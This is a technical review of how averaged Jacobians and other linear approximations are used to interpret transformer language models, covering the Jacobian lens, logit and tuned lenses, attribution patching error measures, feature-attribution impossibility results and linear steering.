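Averaging keeps effects that are similar across inputs but can erase effects that differ. Suppose the output is the product h₁·h₂, and h₂ is 5 on half of the inputs and −5 on the rest. The slope for h₁ equals h₂, so raising h₁ by 1 raises the output by 5 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 5 on the rest. The average slope is zero, so the fixed map gives h₁ no effect. Likewise, if the whole Jacobian is A on half of the inputs and −A on the rest, its average is zero however large the entries of A are.

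Zero is still the best single slope here. A slope of 5 is exact on half of the inputs but off by 10 on the others, for a mean squared error of 50, compared with 25 for a slope of zero. A different average cannot fix this, because the problem comes from using one linear map for all inputs. A near-zero entry in an averaged map can therefore mean either that a unit has no effect or that its effects cancel. Averaging the absolute slopes as well distinguishes the two cases, and in this example that average is 5.

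### One relation at a time

Jacobians are more likely to agree if the inputs are similar. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians only over prompts that express the same relation between a subject and an object. Their map for the relation "plays instrument" produces "trumpet" from the model's representation of "Miles Davis".

Let s be the subject's activations at an intermediate layer, and F(s) the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. For an example subject sᵢ with Jacobian Jᵢ, the tangent is F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ). The average of the tangents for n examples is a linear relational embedding:

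F(s) ≈ W·s + c, with W = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ and c = (1/n) Σᵢ (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

The averaged Jacobian tended to underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by a scaling factor β greater than 1. Normalisation is a likely cause of the underestimate. In the earlier RMSNorm example, swapping the two entries changed the score by −1.2, but the ordinary gradient predicted a change of only −0.19.

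The scaling factor β corrects the slope but not the constant. For example, the two-unit network g(h₁, h₂) = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) + h₁·h₂ has gradients (0, 0) and (2, 3) at the inputs (0, 0) and (2, 1), and its tangents there have constants 0 and −3. The average of the two tangents is h₁ + 1.5h₂ − 1.5, which predicts that the outputs at the two inputs differ by 3.5, but they differ by 4. Setting β to 8/7 makes the difference exact, but the predictions are then −1.5 and 2.5 instead of 0 and 4.

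With a handful of examples per relation, the maps reproduced the model's own answer for most subjects in about half of the relations tested. In the other half, a single linear map failed to do this even though the subjects shared a relation.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages over general text instead of a single relation. Let hₜ be the residual stream at token position t in the chosen layer, and zₛ the final residual stream at position s. The lens matrix is

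J = E[∂zₛ/∂hₜ], for s ≥ t

where E is the average over positions t, over the same and later positions s, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. To read an activation h, the method computes

softmax(U·norm(J·h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. Each row of U·J is a direction in the layer that belongs to one token, and these directions can serve for interventions.

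Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to output a word when a direction is active. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes this tendency with the direction's particular use in that prompt. They include later positions because a concept can affect words that come long after the token where it appears.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that, for each prompt, computing the maps takes one forward pass and as many backward passes as the residual stream has entries. This computation runs once per model, and each reading then takes a single matrix product. The paper notes that the reference code sums over the later positions instead of averaging. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, which attract unusual amounts of attention and have atypical statistics.

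The lens has no constant term, unlike a linear relational embedding. J·h leaves out what the upper layers would output at h = 0, so it is not an estimate of the final residual stream. The lens is meant to rank tokens, and a constant would push the same tokens up or down on every input.

Gurnee and colleagues varied most parts of the recipe for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Choice | Default | Alternatives | Effect |
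|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the map ends | Second-to-last | Last | The last layer can add noisy tokens |
| Attention patterns | Gradient passes through them | Frozen | Freezing can increase the effect of interventions |
| Average | Mean | Median | Mean slightly better at finding intermediate concepts |
| Number of prompts | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | Better than older lenses from 10 prompts, modest gains after that |
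| Text | Like training data | Narrower text, or fewer positions | No meaningful improvement |

They also restricted the average to only the current position or only later ones. With only the current position, the lens found intermediate concepts just slightly more often than the simplest older method did. Much of its advantage therefore comes from including effects on later tokens.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

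The logit lens, which nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020), is an older method that also turns a layer's activations into scores for tokens. It applies the model's output step directly to the intermediate residual stream, which amounts to replacing J with the identity matrix. This assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer, which is reasonable near the output but less so in earlier layers.

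In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues instead train a linear map with a constant, A·h + c, for each layer. According to the *Tuned Lens* software documentation, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the map's predicted distribution over tokens and the model's actual output. The trained map can correct for representations that rotate, shift or stretch between layers.

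Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". From lower to higher layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Layers are numbered here on a scale from 0 for the first to 100 for the last. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

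A larger test used six kinds of prompt that require a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the next token. Examples of these concepts include the correct spelling of a misspelt word and the planned rhyme for the next line of a poem. The test measured how often the concept appeared among the top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of k into one score.

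The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for questions like the one about Mars and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last. It found almost nothing in the evocative passages and the poems, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. The choice of test partly explains this, because training a map to predict the next token does little to make it rank anything else highly.

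The researchers also test the directions with interventions, which don't rely on the ranked lists. To swap "Mars" for another planet, they fit the activation with the lens directions for the two words, exchange the two coefficients, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They check whether the model gives the answer that the new planet implies. In all three model sizes tested, swaps succeeded substantially more often with Jacobian lens directions than with the other lenses' directions. Removing the direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much on the multi-step questions.

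The swaps are stronger evidence than the removals. The Jacobian lens picks directions by their effect on the output, so removing one should change the output more than removing other directions would. This selection does not explain why swapping in a new concept leads to the specific answer that concept implies.

The order reversed when the lenses were used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every layer, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens was the least accurate through most of the network, behind even the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want to read intermediate steps, but it makes the Jacobian lens the wrong choice for a surrogate meant to reproduce the upper network's output.

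### What the tuned lens's constant does

In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts the next token much better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of this advantage comes from the constant c. The two lenses' directions were almost the same in these layers (cosine similarity around 0.9), and removing c reduced the divergence between their predictions to near zero.

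The constant is the same for every input, so the gain from it reflects what text is like on average rather than anything in the activation. If commas are common, a lens that always ranks them highly will be right fairly often. Good agreement with the model's output is therefore poor evidence that a fixed map has captured the upper layers, unless the map also matches the output better than the constant alone.

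An attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium also failed in its main test, which measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token for 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and 22 of the 23 layers of the medium one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

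Setting all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero improved the correct token's rank because it favored common tokens, which are often correct. The Jacobian lens then performed best at 7 of the 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all of them were generic filler.

The Jacobian lens had the worst next-token prediction loss of the three, as in the original findings. A second test is stronger evidence against it because it scored the tokens that appeared one to five positions later, which the average over later positions should help to predict. The Jacobian lens was worse at every distance, and in the larger model the gap grew with distance.

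Neither test looked for unspoken intermediate concepts, so the main claim for the Jacobian lens remains untested on GPT-2. The models were also small (up to 355 million parameters), and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, a researcher cannot assume the Jacobian lens is better for every model.

### Which directions survive the average

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what makes an effect survive. Let v be a direction of length 1 in the chosen layer. For a given context and a given number of tokens between source and target, which they call the lag, the Jacobian K turns v into a response K·v in the final layer. They describe these responses with three numbers:

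- a is the average length of the responses, before any cancellation.
- ρ_lag is the share of this length that remains after averaging over lags within each context.
- ρ_context is the share that remains after then averaging over contexts.

Multiplying them gives the length of the averaged response:

‖J·v‖ = ρ_context · ρ_lag · a

The table applies this to three directions, with two equally common contexts and an even number of lags.

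| Response in the final layer | a | ρ_lag | ρ_context | Averaged response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 5, opposite sign in the two contexts | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Length 4, sign flips with every token | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length 1, always the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the weakest effect remains. If nothing remains after averaging over lags, ρ_context is defined as zero. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, last for many tokens and do not depend much on context. The topic of a document should fit this description better than the grammatical type of the current word, which changes from token to token. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" can make an otherwise steady effect depend on context.

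The equation holds for any collection of matrices, so only measurements can show whether real language models have directions with steady effects. Ostrow and colleagues measured all three numbers on new text for the strongest input directions of the averaged Jacobian in four open models. The values were consistently higher than for random directions and fell steadily from the strongest direction to weaker ones. Directions in which the activations vary most also had large effects. In Qwen3-14B, these effects were about as large as those of the lens directions after the first five directions.

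The lens's direction for a token is a mixture of these strongest directions. Each one's share depends on its strength and on how well its effect in the final layer aligns with the token's logit.

The theory also explains why the lens describes so little of an activation. The equation doesn't include how much the activations vary along a direction, so a direction that remains after averaging may explain almost none of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues found that a combination of up to 25 token directions typically accounts for at most 10% of this variance.

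This small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the output. In one of their experiments, Sonnet 4.5 is prompted to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part made of 16 token directions, which holds 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder, which holds the rest. Swapping one item's small part for another's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. The task suits the lens because the output is a word and the lens selects directions by their effect on words.

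Ostrow and colleagues suggest multiplying the Jacobian at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, to look for other effects. With ω = 0 this is the ordinary lens. With ω = π the multipliers alternate between −1 and 1, so a response that changes sign with every token adds up and a steady one cancels.

### An average unlike any of its members

Even when the Jacobians don't cancel completely, their average can behave differently from every one of them. Suppose a layer has two units, and the Jacobian rotates the activations by 60° clockwise on half of the inputs and 60° anticlockwise on the rest. Each rotation changes an activation's direction but preserves its length. In the average, the sideways parts cancel, so the averaged map multiplies every activation by cos 60° = ½ without rotating it.

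Ostrow and colleagues point out that if the Jacobians lie on a curved surface, their average can easily lie off it. For example, an average of rotations is usually not a rotation. They also compared the 100 largest singular values of individual Jacobians with those of the mean, midway through the layers of four open models, and found that the mean was distinct from the individual matrices.

Averaging over prompts limits what a researcher can conclude from the matrix's structure. The averaged matrix's strongest direction need not be the strongest on any prompt, and its rank need not match the number of directions the model uses at once. Each entry is still the average of the corresponding slopes, but singular values and directions are nonlinear functions of the whole matrix, so they are generally not the averages of their per-prompt values.

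### The average as a least-squares fit

If the averaged Jacobian may resemble none of its members, it needs some other justification. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that it approximates the best linear fit to the upper network. Write f(h) for the average of the final residual stream over the current and later positions. The least-squares fit chooses W and c to minimise

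E‖f(h) − (W·h + c)‖²

and the best matrix is

W* = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

This formula uses only the values of f, whereas the Jacobian lens uses only its slopes. Integration by parts connects them. If p is the probability density of the activations, and f does not grow too fast, then

E[∂f/∂h] = −E[f(h) · (∇ log p(h))ᵀ]

For a normal distribution with mean μ, the gradient of log p is −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this into the right-hand side gives W* exactly. So when the activations are normally distributed, the average slope equals the least-squares slope, however curved f is.

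For other distributions, the two can differ greatly. The table compares them for the function h³, whose slope is 3h², using three distributions with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Distribution of h | Average slope | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 3 | 1 |
| 0 on 99% of inputs, otherwise −10 or 10 | 3 | 100 |

In the last row, the few extreme values dominate the least-squares fit, and the average slope misses most of their effect. Ostrow and colleagues object to the least-squares reading for this reason, because transformer activations are far from normal, with heavy tails and a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

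Yan and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and derive the resulting bias. In Qwen3-8B, they found that both this bias and the error from curvature shrink as the chosen layer gets closer to the output, which they offer as an explanation for the lens's poor readings in early layers. For a map without a constant term, the mean squared error splits into three parts:

E‖f(h) − J·h‖² = R + E‖(W* − J)(h − μ)‖² + ‖E[f(h)] − J·μ‖²

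R is the error of the best linear fit and comes from curvature. The middle term comes from using the average slope instead of the least-squares slope, and is zero when activations are normally distributed. The last term comes from leaving out the constant term, so the Jacobian lens can have a large error even where the least-squares reading is correct.

The derivation also treats the output as a function of one position's activations, but in a transformer the output depends on activations at other positions too. This can make the Jacobian differ from the least-squares fit whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose the output is h + k, where k comes from an earlier token and equals h in ordinary text. Raising h alone by 1 raises the output by 1, so the Jacobian is 1. A least-squares fit of the output on h gives a slope of 2, because k rises whenever h does.

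The least-squares slope is right for predicting the output from h, while the Jacobian is right for the effect of changing h. Gurnee and colleagues make this distinction when they call the tuned lens's training correlational rather than causal. For example, an activation that represents "Mars" in a question about colour usually occurs alongside other signs that the answer will be "red", and a fitted map uses that association.

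### Better averages for the early layers

In roughly the first third of a model, the Jacobian lens mostly produces noise. These early layers may contain nothing readable, or the averaged Jacobian may be a poor estimate over so many layers. The R-lens tests the second explanation by computing the same average from the frozen gradients of relevance patching.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, includes both versions for the same models. The forward values are identical in each pair, so any difference in the readings comes from the backward pass.

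The main test of the R-lens measures how often a known intermediate concept appears among the top ten tokens, averaged over layers. The R-lens did better in every model tested except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, where it had no advantage. (Dense models use all their parameters on every token, while mixture-of-experts models use only some.) The gain appeared both over all layers and over the first half of them, and it grew with model size. It was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters.

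Concepts also appeared at earlier layers with the R-lens than with the Jacobian lens. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th there.

A concept read from an early layer could be an association that the model never uses, so the developers removed the directions for intermediate concepts and checked the answers to 30 multi-step questions. Removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than removing those of the other lenses, except in two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. At least part of the noise in early layers therefore comes from the ordinary gradient and not from a lack of readable content.

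Another source of noise is the choice of token positions. In the GPT-2 experiment, leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far worse than the logit lens. Yan and colleagues instead select positions by the size of their Jacobians. They found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size, and that averaging over only the top 10% to 20% of positions made the lens significantly better at finding intermediate concepts.

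The J++ lens groups positions by what the activations look like. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, cluster the activations at each layer and average the Jacobian separately within each cluster, using the R-lens's backward pass. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, there are eight clusters, and a weighted sum combines their Jacobians into one matrix:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

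The weights, which can be negative, are fitted so that the lens finds the intermediate step in a set of labelled questions, such as "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readings. They report that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. The comparison somewhat favours the J++ lens because the weights are fitted to this kind of task.

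Clustering could in principle solve the problem of opposite Jacobians, but only if each cluster kept its own map. In the example with slopes of 5 and −5, two clusters would separate the two cases. Averaging their maps with equal weights gives zero again, while weights of 1 and 0 give 5, which has the wrong sign on half of the inputs. With fitted weights, the matrix also no longer estimates the average effect of an activation over ordinary text.

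Most of these comparisons come from the developers of the lens being tested, who used their own test sets. A survey of lens variants, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), points to WorkspaceBench, a shared benchmark that would allow a comparison on equal terms.

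## Measuring how accurate the linear function is

The lens comparisons mostly test whether a linear map brings up the right word. A linear surrogate also predicts how much the output will change, and researchers can check those predictions with activation patching. For a set S of units, the measured and predicted effects of moving them to their baseline values are

Δ(S) = g(h) − g(h with the units in S set to b)

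Δ̂(S) = Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − bᵢ), summed over the units in S

Which error matters depends on what the surrogate is for.

| Check | Quantity | Use it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the total | Δ̂(all units) − [g(h) − g(b)] | Dividing a prediction among units |
| Single replacements | Δ̂(i) − Δ(i) | Estimating the effect of one component |
| Joint replacements | Δ̂(S) − Δ(S) | Testing circuits |
| Rank agreement | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | Sorting components by importance |
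| Recall of the largest effects | Share of the k largest measured effects that are also among the k largest estimates | Choosing what to patch |
| Error by step size | Error when the activations move only a fraction t of the way to b | Steering and other partial changes |

### The gap in the total

In the two-unit example, the linear function that uses the gradient at h gives a total change of 7, while the actual change is 4. This error is large enough to reject the function for dividing the prediction between the two units.

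A gap of zero proves much less, because it is easy to produce. Multiplying both contributions by 4/7 makes them add up to 4, but it also makes the estimates for single units, which were exact, 43% too small.

When the weights are path-averaged gradients, the linear function matches the network's change in output between the baseline and the input by construction. Checking for this match therefore only tests the numerical integration, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's results show that it is a poor test of that.

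### The impossibility theorem

Completeness also reveals little about how the output responds to a small change in the input. For example, suppose two networks each have one input h and a baseline of 0. Network A outputs h. Network B's output rises linearly from 0 at h = 0 to 1.1 at h = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. At h = 1 both outputs are 1, so any complete method gives h a contribution of 1 in both networks. But a small increase in h from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

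*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of example to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Here, a method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, it gives every feature the contribution that feature would get from its own function alone.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the contributions and wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows when one feature moves within a given interval around its actual value. It has two conditions:

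- The feature can vary continuously beyond this interval, and the baseline distribution has some probability there.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, every test based on the contributions satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

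Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. For a coin toss that ignores the model, the two add up to exactly 1. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour inside the interval and any chosen contribution by bending the function outside the interval.

Because a worst-case result might matter little if the bad cases were rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. At x = 1, with suitable baselines, the contribution and the slope had opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the functions.

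They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

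The theorem does not rule out every way of learning how a model behaves. The gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes, though how small depends on the model. All the methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly. Researchers can also run the model repeatedly instead of relying on contributions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and an over 90% chance of detecting sensitivity where it exists, if the model's slope has a known limit. Evidence about how trained networks behave could also help, since the theorem assumes nothing about training.

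For a hidden layer, g takes the place of the model, and activation patching directly tests how changing an activation affects the output. Despite the theorem, integrated gradients can still be useful for dividing the total change in output among activations, but a positive contribution is not evidence that raising the activation would raise the output.

### Single and joint replacements

Errors on single replacements need a common scale. Dividing each error by the component's own effect produces huge numbers when that effect is near zero. Zhang and Wang instead take the five components with the largest measured effects, average the absolute errors on them, and divide by the range of measured effects:

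top-5 relative error = mean of |Δ̂(i) − Δ(i)| over the top five / (largest Δ − smallest Δ)

For attribution patching, this measure varies from about 7% to 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. One component with an extreme effect can widen the range of effects and make the errors on the other components look small, so it helps to plot the individual estimates too.

Low error on single replacements does not carry over to joint ones. If g is smooth, the second-order part of a joint effect includes a term for each pair of components:

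δᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · δⱼ

Here δᵢ is the change in component i, and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of g with respect to components i and j. In the two-unit example, the product h₁·h₂ has a cross derivative of 1 and the changes are −2 and −1, so the term is 2, which is the double counting of the product found earlier.

The 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL form 719,400 pairs, too many to check one by one. Patching random groups of several sizes gives an estimate of the joint error with less computation.

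### Rankings and shortlists

The rank measure in the table is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's correlation also compares ranks, while Pearson's correlation compares the values but ignores their overall scale. On factual questions, Zhang and Wang report τ from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B, which means that about 68% and 86% of pairs, respectively, were in the right order. The top-5 relative error for Gemma-2-2B on those questions was 52%, so estimates can be ranked fairly well even when their sizes are badly wrong.

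Researchers who plan to patch only a shortlist need good recall more than good agreement over the whole ranking. On the task with two names, 95% of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects in GPT-2 were also among the top 20 estimates. One head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimate, because the estimate was 4.4 times too small, so patching only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. On the task of completing a span of years, the overlap in the top five was only 70%.

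### From small changes to full size

The last check moves the activations only part of the way and compares the error at several distances. In the two-unit example, with the gradient taken at h, the results are:

| Fraction of the way to b | True drop | Estimated drop | Error | Error relative to true drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 1.625 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 8% |
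| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 75% |

For a smooth function, doubling a small step roughly quadruples the error. That happens here when the step grows from 0.25 to 0.5, but from 0.5 to 1 the error grows sixfold because the ReLU switches off in between. A jump like this shows that the gradient at h no longer describes the function well, even if it was accurate for smaller steps.

The check also catches coding mistakes. If the relative error does not shrink towards zero with the step, then either the gradient is wrong, the point sits on a kink, or the weights are not point gradients. (Frozen and path-averaged gradients can fail this test legitimately.)

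### Linear models for steering

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compute these vectors from a linear approximation of each transformer layer. If φ is the layer, z̄ the average activations for a set of example prompts and A the Jacobian at z̄, the error for a displacement d is

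r(d) = φ(z̄ + d) − φ(z̄) − A·d

They assume that near z̄ the size of r(d) is at most ½L‖d‖², where L measures how curved the layer is. An error made in one layer then passes through all the later ones. Their bound on the displacement at layer k adds these errors up:

‖dₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖·‖d₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖·(‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖dᵢ‖²), summed over layers i < k

Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁ is the product of the steered layers' matrices between the two points, so it describes how much an earlier error grows or shrinks. The term εᵢ is there because running the network from one layer's average activations does not produce exactly the next layer's average activations.

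The bound held at every layer in ten test runs of Gemma-2-2B. However, Skifstad and colleagues estimated each L from the largest error ratio they observed in sampled runs, so the bound could fail on a new prompt.

Their method computes the matrices once and reuses them, which works only if the Jacobians are similar across inputs. They compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the strongest output directions matched. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

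This score doesn't depend on the input directions or their signs. The Jacobians A and −A would score a perfect 1, although they predict opposite effects. High scores therefore show that a layer tends to write in the same directions, but not that it has one shared linear map.

The steering was effective. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, it reduced toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.18%. But the controller can tolerate a rough linear model because it measures the actual activations at each layer and adjusts the next correction. A surrogate that replaces all the upper layers at once cannot correct its errors this way.

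### Component type and layer

In an early test on GPT-2 small, Nanda plotted attribution patching's estimates against activation patching's results. The estimates were poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, but good for the outputs of other layers and of single heads, and for heads' queries, keys and values. Nanda's explanation is that the approximation works best when a patch changes only a small part of the residual stream.

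The later measurements by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues agree with the earlier ones for attention outputs in GPT-2 small but show a very low correlation for MLP outputs. The first MLP layer alone could cause much of this if its effects are large. Checking this would require separate results for each layer, because the reported correlation pools them.

Researchers increasingly patch features instead of raw units. A sparse autoencoder, a common source of features, rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of feature directions vᵢ, few of them active at a time:

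x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + c + ε

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, c is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies attribution patching to the features and to ε. The gradient for a feature is the dot product of the ordinary gradient and the feature's direction, ∇g·vᵢ. The estimates for all the features and ε therefore add up to the estimate for the raw activations, so switching to features cannot make the estimate for the whole layer more accurate. It does change which parts of the layer a researcher can replace separately, and the error for those parts may be larger or smaller.

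The code has to treat ε as a constant in the backward pass. Otherwise the reconstruction cancels out of the sum, and every feature gets a gradient of exactly zero.

Marks and colleagues found that the estimates were generally good but sometimes too low. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports weaker results. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was low before layer 6, whereas the original work had trouble only before layer 2. For features outside the residual stream, the estimates were adequate only in the last third of the model. Possible reasons for the weaker results include worse autoencoders, a harder task and summing effects over many tokens.

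Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, checked predictions of the sign of the effect of removing a feature in four pairs of models and autoencoders. Among features whose removal had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which is trained to detect a behaviour from the activations, predicted the right sign in only 17–35%. This strongly supports using gradients rather than correlations to choose which features to change, although a prediction with the right sign can still have the wrong size.

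A test of features should also include those that are off at the start. Some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the most active features, and an intervention can change which ones they keep. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) finds that such switches account for most of the change in feature activations. A first-order estimate that covers only the features that were already active leaves out these switches.

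### Circuit scores on MIB

The MIB benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues also used to compare baselines, tests joint replacements on a large scale. They replace everything outside a circuit C with activations from a contrasting prompt and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combine the results in two ways:

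CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where k is the share of edges kept. CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model. CMD is the score from the earlier comparison of baselines, where lower is better. The next table gives CMD for five of the combinations of task and model.

| Method | Two names, GPT-2 small | Two names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
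|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Averaging the gradient helped a lot on the two-name task in Qwen but hurt on the science questions. Including whole components gave poor results throughout, partly because including one component counts as including all its outgoing edges.

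Exact patching measures the effect of each single edge without estimation error, yet on Qwen it did far worse than the gradient methods. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may explain the result. Another possible explanation is that the effects of single edges don't predict what happens when thousands change together. In either case, a good circuit score does not show that the individual estimates are accurate.

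CMD also depends mostly on large circuits, because it integrates over the share of edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more would still score about 0.03. For researchers who want small circuits, f at those sizes is therefore more informative.

Methods with similar names can also differ in where they take the gradient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which reruns the benchmark with relevance patching, points out that single-step EAP-IG takes the gradient at the contrasting prompt, while EAP takes it at the original prompt.

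### Logits, differences and probabilities

The choice of output score can create error even if the rest of the upper network is linear. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and a patch moves their logit difference d between 6 and −2. The probability of the first answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The table gives the size of the change in each score and the linear estimates from each end.

| Score | Actual change | Estimate from d = 6 | Estimate from d = −2 |
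|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Log probability | 2.12 | 0.02 | 7.05 |
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

When the model is confident, both probability scores are saturated, so the estimates are nearly zero. The estimate of 0.84 is accurate only by chance, because the slope rises and then falls along the path.

A single logit avoids saturation, but it can rise along with all the others without changing the prediction. The difference between two logits removes this common shift. Nanda recommends it because it also cancels the effects of parts of the model that raise both logits equally. The difference therefore does not measure those effects, and it does not show whether a third answer has a higher logit than both.

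Nanda also warns that patching results can be misleading when the two prompts have opposite answers. If the logit difference runs from −3 to 3, a patch that only destroys all information about the names brings it to 0, which looks like half of a full recovery.

Error figures from studies that use different scores are not directly comparable. For example, Zhang and Wang use the log probability of the correct token, so some of their error may come from the final step rather than the layers below it.

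### The same test on two robot models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* tested a second robot-control model, GR00T N1.7, and got a very different result from the near-zero correlation for π0.5. The study patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the part that generates movements, using the models' training loss on recorded demonstrations as the score. Attribution patching used 10,000 recorded steps, and activation patching checked a subset of the layers.

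| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
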